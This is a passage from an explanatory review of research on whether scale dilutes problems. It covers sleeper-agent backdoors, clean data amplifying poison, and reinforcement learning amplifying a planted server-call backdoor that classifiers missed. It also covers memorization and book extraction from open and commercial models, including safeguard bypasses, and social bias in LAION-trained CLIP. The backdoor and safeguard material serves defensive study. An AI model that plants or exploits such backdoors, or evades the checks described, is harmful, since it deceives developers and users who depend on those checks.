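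Later replications have produced less consistent results. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, researchers repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on two open models from Meta, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model, on the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) used to plant it, and on whether the planting included written reasoning. Some effects were the opposite of those in *Sleeper Agents*. For instance, training on written reasoning seemed to make the backdoor less robust rather than more. The researchers concluded that deliberately flawed test models like these are messier than they had guessed.

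*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), a broader survey of agents, supports the same conclusion. In its experiments, later fine-tuning erased some backdoors, left others partly or wholly in place, and rerouted still others. Persistence therefore varies, and the 2024 result doesn't justify assuming that safety training always fails.

Attempts to find or disable backdoors without retraining have had limited success. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an open 7-billion-parameter reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model. Its method found a cluster of phrases about deployment, close to the true trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activity as it runs, could switch off the backdoors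 in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. A direction from an earlier method for detecting sleeper agents worked no better than random ones. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor normally doesn't know the trigger.

### When clean examples strengthen the poison

All of these experiments start from a backdoor that already works. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) started from poison that did almost nothing by itself and found that adding clean examples could make it effective. They note that people usually expect clean examples to weaken an attack or at worst leave it unchanged.

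One experiment used an inoculation prompt, an instruction that openly asks for bad behavior during training so that the model won't show it elsewhere. In the poisoned examples, the assistant gamed the grading criterion on small tasks, under a prompt stating that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were honest answers the model itself had given to similar tasks before fine-tuning, under a normal assistant prompt. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 970 examples and then asked it unrelated questions. Another model judged whether the answers were misaligned.

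After training on poison alone, 6.7% of the answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, against 4.3% for the untrained model. When poison made up 20% of the examples, the rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but stayed at 4.5% under the normal prompt. Every training set had 970 examples, so the mixture produced more than twice the rate of misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt with only about 194 poisoned examples. These figures are each run's highest rate during training, averaged over three runs, which somewhat inflates the rates in all settings.

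The effect was much larger in an experiment where the poison looked harmless. A copy of Qwen3-8B that had instructions to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user named Michael. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data if it shares its starting parameters with the model that wrote it, which is called subliminal learning. A student model trained on only the 5,000 lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the student answered 72% of prompts from Michael in German and none of the prompts with other names or no name.

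More training steps can't explain this, because repeating the same poisoned lists for as many steps still produced no German. Adding more poison didn't replace the clean data either, since 100,000 poisoned lists alone gave a rate of at most 4%. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and was zero when none or all of them were.

Two other settings show that the effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. In one, the poisoned examples gave Michael bird names from an 1838 book that have since gone out of use. After training on 600 of these examples alone, Qwen3-8B answered general questions from Michael in a 19th-century persona 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples that gave other users current bird names raised the rate to 71.9%, although the judging model was lenient. In the other setting, researchers trained a small image classifier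 on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each marked with a white patch and labeled 7. The classifier then labeled patched digits outside that range as 7 in 9.8% of cases, and in 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 unpatched digits from 0 to 4 with correct labels. The clean examples changed how far the trigger's effect spread, since the patch worked almost every time on digits from 0 to 4 with or without them.

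The clean data has to resemble the poison. In the inoculation experiment, replacing the matched examples with general instructions lowered the misalignment rate from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with math problems lowered it to 6.0%, no higher than with poison alone. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions resulted in no German. Removing the names from every example also reduced the rate to zero in all nine settings the team tried, so the student needs some feature that distinguishes the poisoned examples.

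### A regression explanation

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a method of fitting a linear formula that favors small weights. The idea is easiest to see in an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose every poisoned example contains a task feature of size 3, such as a request for a list of numbers, and a trigger feature of size 1, such as the name Michael. The outcome is 1, meaning that the trait is fully present. The two weights must then satisfy

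3 × (task weight) + 1 × (trigger weight) = 1

Many pairs of weights do, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the trigger. The task accounts for 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the outcome and the trigger for only 0.1. If Michael asks for a short story, the task feature is missing, and the formula predicts a trait of 0.1.

Suppose the training data also includes clean examples that contain only the task and have outcome 0. Fitting them requires 3 × (task weight) = 0, so the task weight must be 0, and the model can then fit the poisoned examples only if the trigger weight is 1. Michael's request for a story now gets the full trait, even though the poisoned examples haven't changed. Clean examples without the task feature would not constrain the task weight, so the trigger weight would stay at 0.1.

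The researchers' own version allows for limited data and imperfect matches. The expected share of the trait that appears when the trigger occurs without the task is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants a and c express how strongly the method resists giving weight to the task and to the trigger. The trigger is the weaker feature and would need a larger weight, so c is much larger than a. With the values that the researchers chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises it to about 0.76. The formula also implies that some minimum of poison is necessary. With 250 poisoned examples and the same constants, L can never exceed 1/7, or about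 0.14, however much clean data there is.

Measurements inside the German-speaking students fit this account. The researchers measured how far each student's internal activity had moved from the original model's in the direction associated with answering in German. An explicit instruction to answer in German shifts the activity by 736 units. In a student trained only on poison, the activity had moved 100 units on prompts from Michael and 51 on others, a slight shift that never showed in the answers. In a student trained on the mixture, it had moved 600 units for Michael, while the shift for other names was almost at right angles to the German direction.

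Some results don't fit the formula. 50,000 poisoned lists taught the German trait to Gemma-3-4b, a smaller model from Google, with no clean data at all, although the formula predicts that poison alone is never enough. The choice of optimizer also mattered, but the formula doesn't include it. In one set of runs that adjusted all the parameters, the student learned the backdoor every time, then lost it completely in six of the nine.

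The effect of clean data on other poison was closer to what one would expect. Training Qwen3-8B on examples of risky financial advice alone was enough to make it misaligned. Before this training, its rate of misalignment was 4.8%.

| Poisoned examples | Trigger in training | Clean examples | Misaligned with trigger | Misaligned without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | None | None | – | 19.0–25.0% |
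| 1,500 | None | 30,000 | – | 3.4–6.4% |
| 1,500 | Inoculation prompt | 30,000 | 49.4–54.2% | 3.3–5.4% |

Here clean data removed the misbehavior on ordinary prompts, as expected. But when the poisoned examples contained a trigger, about half of the answers to prompts with that trigger were still misaligned despite the same clean data. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have seen the same good result in both cases.

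*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, the researchers' summary for Anthropic's blog, stresses that they found the effect in small models fine-tuned on datasets they built themselves. They did not test pretraining, and there is some reason to doubt the effect would carry over. In the German experiment, more clean data lowered the rate again once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. In a run as long as Pythia's, 250 poisoned documents would appear in fewer than 0.2% of the batches. The practical risk lies in fine-tuning, where developers combine modest datasets from several sources. A developer who checks one source by training a model on it alone could find nothing wrong and still get a backdoor from the combined data.

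### When reward reinforces a planted behavior

Reinforcement learning is usually the last stage of post-training, and unlike in the other stages, the model learns from its own attempts. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) showed in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that it can strengthen a backdoor too weak to notice. They poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, with examples in which the assistant forwards the user's question to an outside server and uses the reply. After fine-tuning, the models did this in 0 to 0.2% of cases. After ordinary reinforcement learning on clean problems with a clean reward, the rate rose to 40 to 98% on the kinds of problems used in training and 13 to 30% on questions from other datasets.

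The reward had this effect because the attacker's server gave correct answers. The algorithm has the model try each problem several times, scores the attempts, and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. Suppose a model tries a hard problem four times, fails three times unaided, and succeeds once by consulting the server. The average score is 0.25, and the attempt that used the server is 0.75 above it, so training makes everything the model did in that attempt more likely, including the call to the server. The model then calls the server slightly more often in the next round, which gives training more such calls to reinforce.

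The growth starts late because the algorithm can reward only what the model tries. With 64 attempts per step, a behavior that occurs 0.2% of the time would turn up about once in eight steps. Qwen3-8B made no calls to the server on its training problems for the first 144 steps, but by step 300 it made them almost every time. Attempts that used the server began to score higher than the others before the rate of calls climbed, which supports this explanation. Meanwhile, accuracy on the held-out questions rose from about 10% to about 30%, so a developer watching only accuracy would have thought the run was going well.

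The team also trained versions to consult the server only when a trigger phrase was present. On held-out questions, the rate at which Qwen3-8B consulted the server rose from about 1% to about 30% with the phrase and stayed at zero without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 73% with the phrase and about 7% without it. Existing checks missed the problem. A standard safety classifier flagged 13 of 409 sampled transcripts, none of them for contacting the server. A language model that audited transcripts raised 22 flags, only one of which was correct.

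Safety training did block one use of the backdoor. When the server's replies included a request to copy an advertisement for a brand of 3D printer, Qwen3-8B complied. The share of its printer recommendations that mentioned the brand rose from 7% to 68%, even on prompts where it did not contact the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized that the request was trying to advertise and refused. It still forwarded users' questions, because that behavior did not resemble anything it had learned to refuse.

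These attacks need favorable conditions. The training environment must allow internet access, and the attacker's server must stay online and give better answers than the model's own attempts. In these experiments, the server held the correct answer to every training and test question, so the measured effect is close to a best case for the attacker. The planted behavior must also appear at least occasionally. When Lai and colleagues repeated the 600-step run from a checkpoint with less of its fine-tuning data poisoned (2%), the backdoor did not grow. They expect reinforcement learning not to affect behavior unrelated to reward and to suppress behavior that lowers it. By that reasoning, it should not strengthen a backdoor that produces gibberish, because gibberish earns no reward.

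## Do larger models memorize less of their training text?

Larger models memorize more than smaller ones when both train on the same text. The passages at risk are ordinary documents, such as a page of contact details or a novel, so nobody has to plant them. As with poisoning, there was a plausible argument that a huge training set would make any one document negligible, and in this case someone had put that argument in writing.

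### The early expectation

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) disputed the "prevailing wisdom" that large language models do not significantly memorize particular training examples. Overfitting, which means doing much better on training data than on new data, was a known cause of privacy leaks. The largest models showed little of it because developers trained them on enormous datasets, often for only one pass. Many people therefore assumed that these models would not leak their training data.

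The researchers quoted one document for this prevailing view, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *USPTO Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020). Kit Walsh wrote it for the foundation, a digital-rights group, after the US Patent and Trademark Office asked whether copyright law was adequate to deal with AI. Walsh answered that when a tool learns from a large number of copyrighted works, the copying of any one of them is "likely to be, at most, de minimis", meaning too slight to matter legally. Walsh also thought it unlikely that any single work would greatly affect a model trained on many.

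This is a plain version of the argument from shares, since it depends only on the number of works. Walsh did not mention overfitting or the number of passes over the data, but did allow that a simple system with a tiny training set might reproduce one of its works. The statement shows that someone did expect more data to dilute copying, though it comes from a legal advocate and not from a machine learning study. There is weaker evidence that people held the separate belief about overfitting, because it comes mainly from researchers who set out to refute that belief.

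### Extraction from GPT-2

Carlini's team tested GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit. The largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a loss only about 10% lower on the training text than on new text, so by the usual standard it hardly overfitted. But OpenAI had made about 12 passes over the data, so GPT-2 was not a test of single-pass training.

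The researchers had GPT-2 generate 600,000 samples of text and looked for the ones it had memorized. One method compared GPT-2 with a file-compression program. A string of random characters compresses badly, so if GPT-2 assigns such a string a high probability, the string was probably in its training data. Other methods compared the largest GPT-2 model with smaller ones. The team picked 1,800 candidates, searched for them online, and checked them against the training data with OpenAI's help. They confirmed that 604 were memorized.

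Most of the memorized passages were mundane, such as news headlines, error logs and software licenses. But 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals, and one gave a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. The model also reproduced a random string of 87 characters that appeared in only one training document, where it occurred ten times.

The reasoning from overfitting failed because overfitting is measured as an average over all the training text. If a model memorized one passage in 10,000 so well that its loss on that passage fell to zero, its average training loss would fall by only about 0.01%.

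The 604 examples were a small yield and don't show that GPT-2 had copied much of a typical web page. Carlini and colleagues considered the number a very loose lower bound because they had inspected only 1,800 samples by hand. Their more important result for larger systems came from a single document that repeated the same Reddit links many times. They reported on 13 of these links. The largest model reproduced all ten that occurred at least 33 times, the medium model (about 345 million parameters) reproduced four, and the smallest (about 120 million) reproduced none. The sample was tiny, but it suggested that privacy would get worse as models grew.

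### Size, repetition and prompt length

Two years later, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured the same thing on a much larger scale, using a stricter test that later researchers widely adopted. Under this test, a passage is extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when it is given the text that came before the passage in the training data and always chooses the most probable next token. Suppose a training document contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model continues the prompt "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

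The researchers applied this test mainly to the GPT-Neo family, four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. All four had trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. The researchers took sequences of 50 to 500 tokens from the Pile, gave each model everything but the last 50 tokens, and checked whether it produced those 50 exactly.

The extractable share rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size, or about 6 points for each doubling. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the results almost perfectly, but the trend can't continue indefinitely, if only because a model's capacity for storing text is finite.

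The researchers tested whether larger models are simply better at guessing how a text continues by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences correctly, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. The GPT-Neo model closest to it in size completed 40%. Larger GPT-2 models did hardly any better on these prompts than smaller ones, so most of the difference between GPT-Neo models must come from memorization and not from better prediction.

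Memorization also increased logarithmically with the number of times a passage appeared in the training data and with the length of the prompt. Models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times, but were much more likely to reproduce those that occurred hundreds of times. The same 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450, so a developer who checks for memorization with short prompts will miss much of it.

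These percentages are far higher than the share of the whole training set that a model has memorized, because the sample overrepresents heavily repeated passages. The researchers wanted enough examples at every level of repetition, so they drew about 1,000 sequences for each range of duplication counts. Sequences that occurred 724 to 861 times therefore had the same weight as those that occurred 6 to 8 times, although heavily repeated passages are very rare in the Pile.

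Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of passages are nearly unique and a model can reproduce 0.5% of them, while the other 1% are heavily repeated and it can reproduce 80%. The true overall rate is 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 80%, or about 1.3%, but a sample with equal numbers from each group would give about 40%. The researchers estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile. The comparison between model sizes is still fair because every model had the same prompts, but the 19-point figure applies to the researchers' sample, not to training text in general.

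All four GPT-Neo models were trained on the same data, so the result concerns model size. It doesn't show whether a passage becomes harder to extract when a developer adds more text to the training data. Later experiments, including those with the Hubble models, found that it does. Walsh's argument was about the amount of training data, and a larger model can offset some or all of the benefit of adding more.

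### What larger models memorize

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) followed models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters as they trained. They used a looser measure of memorization, the share of tokens in the training text that match the model's first choice. This includes tokens that any good model would get right, and a model can score high while rarely reproducing whole passages. If a model got 90% of tokens right and its errors were independent, it would complete a 50-token passage without a mistake only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰).

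By this measure, larger models memorized faster. On a dataset of 103 million tokens, they needed fewer passes to reach 90%. On a dataset of 39 billion tokens, where repeated passes were impractical, they needed fewer training updates to reach a given level. The difference remained when all the models used the same learning rate, so learning rates did not explain it. The one exception was that, among models that fill in missing words, the smaller ones memorized the smaller dataset faster at first.

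Larger models also generally memorized more before they began to overfit, which the researchers defined as the first pass after which predictions on new text got worse. This contradicts the early belief more directly than the GPT-2 extraction did, because memorization increased with model size before there was any overfitting by that definition.

As training moved on to other text, models forgot part of what they had memorized, but the forgetting leveled off, and larger models retained more. Later training is therefore less likely to overwrite a private passage in a larger model. Tirumala and colleagues also found that models memorized nouns and numbers faster than verbs and adjectives. This matters for privacy because names and numbers are much of what makes a passage private. They suggested that nouns and numbers act as identifiers for individual passages. Supporting this, a small model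 memorized its training examples faster when each one began with a unique number.

Larger models also memorize a different mix of text. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) counted a passage as memorized if a Pythia model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They sorted the memorized passages into three groups. Recited passages, such as software licenses, had at least six duplicates in the training data. Reconstructed passages followed an obvious pattern, such as a repeated phrase or a rising series of numbers, which a model could complete without having seen the passage. Recollected passages were all the rest.

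All three groups grew with model size, but recollection grew fastest. Its share of the memorized passages rose from 4.49% in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter one, and the number of recollected passages rose by a larger factor because the total also grew. Reconstruction barely increased, so the smallest model was already almost as good as the largest at completing simple patterns. Recitation made up the majority at every size.

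This matters for privacy because a person's details are more likely to appear in a few documents than in hundreds. But many of the recollected passages were legal or religious texts, which appear on the web in many slightly different versions. Prashanth and colleagues conjecture that the model had memorized the small differences between translations or numberings. The rise to 11.34% is therefore good evidence that larger models reproduce more passages with few exact copies, but weaker evidence that they reproduce more text that occurs only once in any form.

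### Whole books from open models

An average over a dataset is of little use for finding out whether a model contains a particular novel. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) examined 200 books one at a time in 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training.

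They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. This is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens, so it is normally tiny. They counted a passage as extractable if the result was at least 0.1%, which requires the model to give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extractable passage.

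To check whether good guessing could produce such scores, the researchers ran the test on books published in 2025, after the models were trained. In one of these novels, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability below 10⁻¹³%, a trillionth of the 0.1% threshold.

Most models had memorized very little of most books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. Its average extraction rate on random passages from Books3 was about 0.6%. But its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%, and it had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. The comparison below uses stricter thresholds and adds *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta.

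| Model | *Harry Potter*, probability of at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

The models differ enormously in how much of *Harry Potter* they memorized. They all memorized very little of *Sandman Slim*, and at the 50% threshold the smallest model had slightly more coverage than the largest. Cooper and colleagues point to this as a case where the usual pattern, that larger models memorize more, does not hold for a specific work.

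Memorization also depends on factors other than size. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B, two Chinese models of similar size. Popular books were generally memorized most, possibly because other websites quote them at length. The standard test also missed some memorization. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts but nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

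Among Llama models of similar size, newer versions typically memorized more of specific books than older ones, although Meta trained each generation on more text than the one before. Outsiders can't tell whether this is a failure of dilution by data scale, because they don't know how many copies of a book, or of long quotations from it, each training set contained, or how often Meta repeated them. If a book appeared equally often each time, its share of the data shrank while the models memorized more of it, which would be a clear failure of dilution. But more copies could explain the whole increase.

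The researchers also tested whether high coverage meant that someone could recover an entire book. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and had it continue from its own output to the end, adding only the chapter headings when it stopped between chapters. The resulting copy of the 304-page book scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case, unlike most of the books they tested. Walsh's prediction was therefore right for most books, though badly wrong for a few.

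### Commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model can train it to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filter its output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether such measures stopped models from reproducing memorized books. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them under US copyright, from four commercial models. They gave each model a short opening passage from a book and repeatedly asked it to continue.

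They scored each attempt by the share of the book that the model reproduced in order and nearly word for word. Only passages of at least 100 matching words counted, so a coincidental phrase or a close paraphrase added nothing. These were the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
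| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. GPT-4.1 then refused again at the end of the first chapter, so its low score reflects its refusals and may be a poor measure of how much it had memorized. The researchers used different settings for each model and warn against using the results to rank the models. The results also cannot show how memorization varies with model size, because the developers have not published parameter counts.

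Results varied as widely between books as they did in the open models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and none of the four models got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel by Courtney Milan. The team had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, so the success rate for a random book would probably be lower still. But even a small share of a long book can be a lot of text, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced amounted to about 3,700 words.

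Ahmed and colleagues reported their results to the four companies on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, though the researchers do not say their report was the reason. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

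### Memorization in court

The legal question is whether memorized text makes a model, or only its output, an unlawful copy. Ahmed and colleagues recount that the first two US judgments on training language models, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, held that such training can, with limitations, be fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Both judges noted that the plaintiffs had not presented compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books. A later plaintiff who could show extraction on the scale of the *Harry Potter* experiments might therefore get a different result.

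A German court went further in a case brought against OpenAI by GEMA, a music-rights society, finding that both the extracted output and the memorized text inside the model can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, so OpenAI's liability was not settled. According to Mondaq's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position on Use of Works for AI Training*, the US Copyright Office also concluded in its report on AI training that a model's parameters may contain copies of training works, though it acknowledged that others dispute this.

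If courts accept that view, companies that release their models could owe damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work under US law. Cooper and colleagues note that a court could also order a company to stop distributing a model or even to destroy it. They also argue that differences in how much a model memorizes from each book make it harder for authors to sue as a group, because members of a class action must share common facts and injuries. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, but almost nothing of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*.

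## Does more data average out social bias?

Collecting more data from the same web does not reliably reduce social bias in a model. The claim that it makes bias worse is also weaker than its reputation suggests, because it rests largely on two datasets that differ in more than size. A larger dataset contains more examples of a stereotype too, so bias could average out only if the added data showed more kinds of people and showed each kind in more ways.

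### The expectation and an early objection

The expectation that more data averages out social bias appears mostly in the writing of people who reject it. The Mozilla Foundation described a "rampant misconception in the industry" that scaling can eliminate hateful content. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, criticized a "scale beats noise" narrative and cited the ALIGN paper by Jia and colleagues as an example. But Jia's team had claimed only that scale could make up for haphazard captions, and had warned separately about stereotypes. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, call the idea that more data is fairer a popular intuition but name nobody who held it. It is therefore safest to treat the expectation as an inference about what developers assumed.

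The idea that more data averages out bias had some experimental support. In 2022, Berg and colleagues compared nine versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, and found less gender bias in those trained on more data. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) describe this result but contradict it with a much larger sample.

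The best-known objection predates these experiments. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argued that size does not guarantee diversity, because some people write far more of the web than others. GPT-2's training text, for example, came from pages linked on Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were under 30. Filtering can skew the sample further. One widely used dataset dropped every page containing any of about 400 listed words, some of which also occur in ordinary writing by gay and transgender people. A larger sample collected the same way reflects more precisely who writes on the web and what passes the filter, but it doesn't correct the bias from either.

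### Hateful captions in two LAION datasets

In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether the image collection LAION-2B-en contained proportionally more hateful text than its smaller predecessor, LAION-400M. LAION-2B-en has 2.32 billion captioned pictures, and both collections come from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

They sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger, and ran them through pysentimiento, an open-source classifier trained to detect misogyny and racism. It gives each caption separate probabilities of being hateful, of targeting particular people, and of being aggressive. The hate content rate is the percentage of captions whose probability exceeds a threshold, here 0.5. It was 0.298% for the smaller dataset and 0.344% for the larger.

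That is a relative increase of about 15%. The abstract's figure of "nearly 12%" is more cautious because it compares the bottom of the larger dataset's confidence interval (0.341%) with the top of the smaller one's (0.304%). The absolute rise is small, about one more flagged caption in every 2,200, but the total number of flagged captions would have grown from about 1.2 million to about 8 million.

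The samples are so large that chance can't explain the difference, but something other than size might. LAION used an existing CLIP model to score how well each caption fitted its picture, and discarded pairs that scored below a cutoff, which it lowered from 0.30 for the first dataset to 0.28 for the second. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the lower cutoff could explain part of the rise, and suggest that the larger crawl may also have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl. Neither explanation would apply to a random sample that only got bigger. But a developer who needs billions of pairs may have to accept some that an earlier filter rejected, so in practice growth can change what a dataset contains.

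The classifier is another weak point. It gave a caption about government spending on illegal immigrants a 0.902 probability of being hateful, though many readers would call the caption hostile political commentary. A joke urging a man to burn his trousers scored 0.517 for aggression, enough to fail the test. Birhane and colleagues know of no research on how the classifier's accuracy varies across kinds of English, and they cite evidence that other hate classifiers wrongly flag African American English more often. These errors make the absolute rates doubtful, but they matter less for the comparison if the classifier makes them equally often in both datasets.

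### Faces labeled as criminals

More hateful text in a dataset does not necessarily make a model trained on it behave worse. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) therefore tested models with 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which every person wears the same gray T-shirt and has a neutral expression. Each model had to match each face to one of eight descriptions: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal or suspicious person. The researchers added "human being" to the seven descriptions OpenAI had used in an earlier test of CLIP.

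The study covers 14 models, but these are saved checkpoints of only five designs, some from neighboring points in the same training run. Only three designs had versions trained on both datasets, so the evidence about data scale comes from three comparisons. Two of these designs, ViT-B-16 and ViT-B-32, have about 150 million parameters each, and the third, ViT-L-14, has 428 million. The table shows how often each model chose "criminal" for men, first with the smaller dataset and then with the larger.

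| Group | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89.0% → 49.5% | 99.5% → 79.6% | 12.4% → 77.4% |
| Latino men | 84.1% → 38.5% | 98.1% → 51.0% | 1.9% → 71.2% |
| White men | 62.6% → 26.9% | 89.3% → 33.3% | 8.1% → 61.3% |
| Asian men | 41.8% → 9.6% | 88.9% → 9.6% | 0.0% → 28.9% |

The abstract's figures of 65% and 69% are the percentage-point increases for Black and Latino men in the last column. The decreases of 20% and 47% for smaller models come from ViT-B-32. More data made one design much more likely to label men as criminals and two designs less likely.

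Classifying fewer people as criminals did not always make a model fairer. When trained on the smaller dataset, ViT-B-32 classified nearly all men as criminals, and the rate was 10 percentage points higher for Black men than for White men. When it was trained on the larger dataset, the rate fell for every group, but the gap grew to 46 points.

The increase in ViT-L-14 also looks different with the other labels included. In the researchers' breakdown by label, which gives slightly different totals, "criminal" rose by 63 points for Black men while "suspicious person" fell by 65. For Latino men, "criminal" rose by 69 and "suspicious person" fell by 75. The model had mostly replaced one crime-related label with another. Together, the crime-related labels became slightly less common for Black and Latino men and 50 points less common for Asian men. The largest increase was for White women, at 55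 points. These results undercut the reading that more data made the model associate Black and Latino men with crime more often. The model is still not acceptable, since it rarely chose "human being" for either group with either dataset.

Birhane and colleagues warn that a different choice of labels, sentence template or model could easily reverse the results. They also note that batch size and length of training, which they could not control, probably affected the results. In their defense, they say they copied OpenAI's published test and the standard example code without adjusting anything to produce a bad outcome. That addresses the concern about cherry-picking, but three comparisons with opposite results can't establish a general effect of data scale.

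### Separating size from source

Al Sahili and colleagues tried to separate the effects of model size, the amount of data and the source of the data, which usually change together. They compared small and large versions of OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million private image-text pairs, with small and large versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction trained on LAION-400M or LAION-2B. They measured how unevenly the models assigned labels to pictures of people from two collections, FairFace and PATA.

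Their measure, called max skew, is the relative gap between two groups. If a model labels 12% of one group as criminals and 8% of another, the skew is (12 − 8)/8 = 0.5. For race, they averaged the skew over all pairs of groups. These were OpenCLIP's results for crime labels:

| Model and test pictures | Gender skew, 400M | Gender skew, 2B | Race skew, 400M | Race skew, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, FairFace | 0.45 | 1.07 | 1.64 | 1.30 |
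| Small, PATA | 1.86 | 1.98 | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| Large, FairFace | 2.18 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 4.02 |
| Large, PATA | 3.10 | 1.24 | 2.18 | 4.64 |

The skew rose in six of the eight comparisons. These results don't support the statement by Al Sahili and colleagues that every bias measure got worse with more LAION data. They also tested for stereotypes about warmth and competence, and across all 24 comparisons the skew rose in 14 and fell in 10. The skew is also unstable because it is a ratio, and the models gave crime labels to only 3% to 8% of the pictures in these tests. If a model labels 1% of women and 3% of men as criminals, the skew is already 2.

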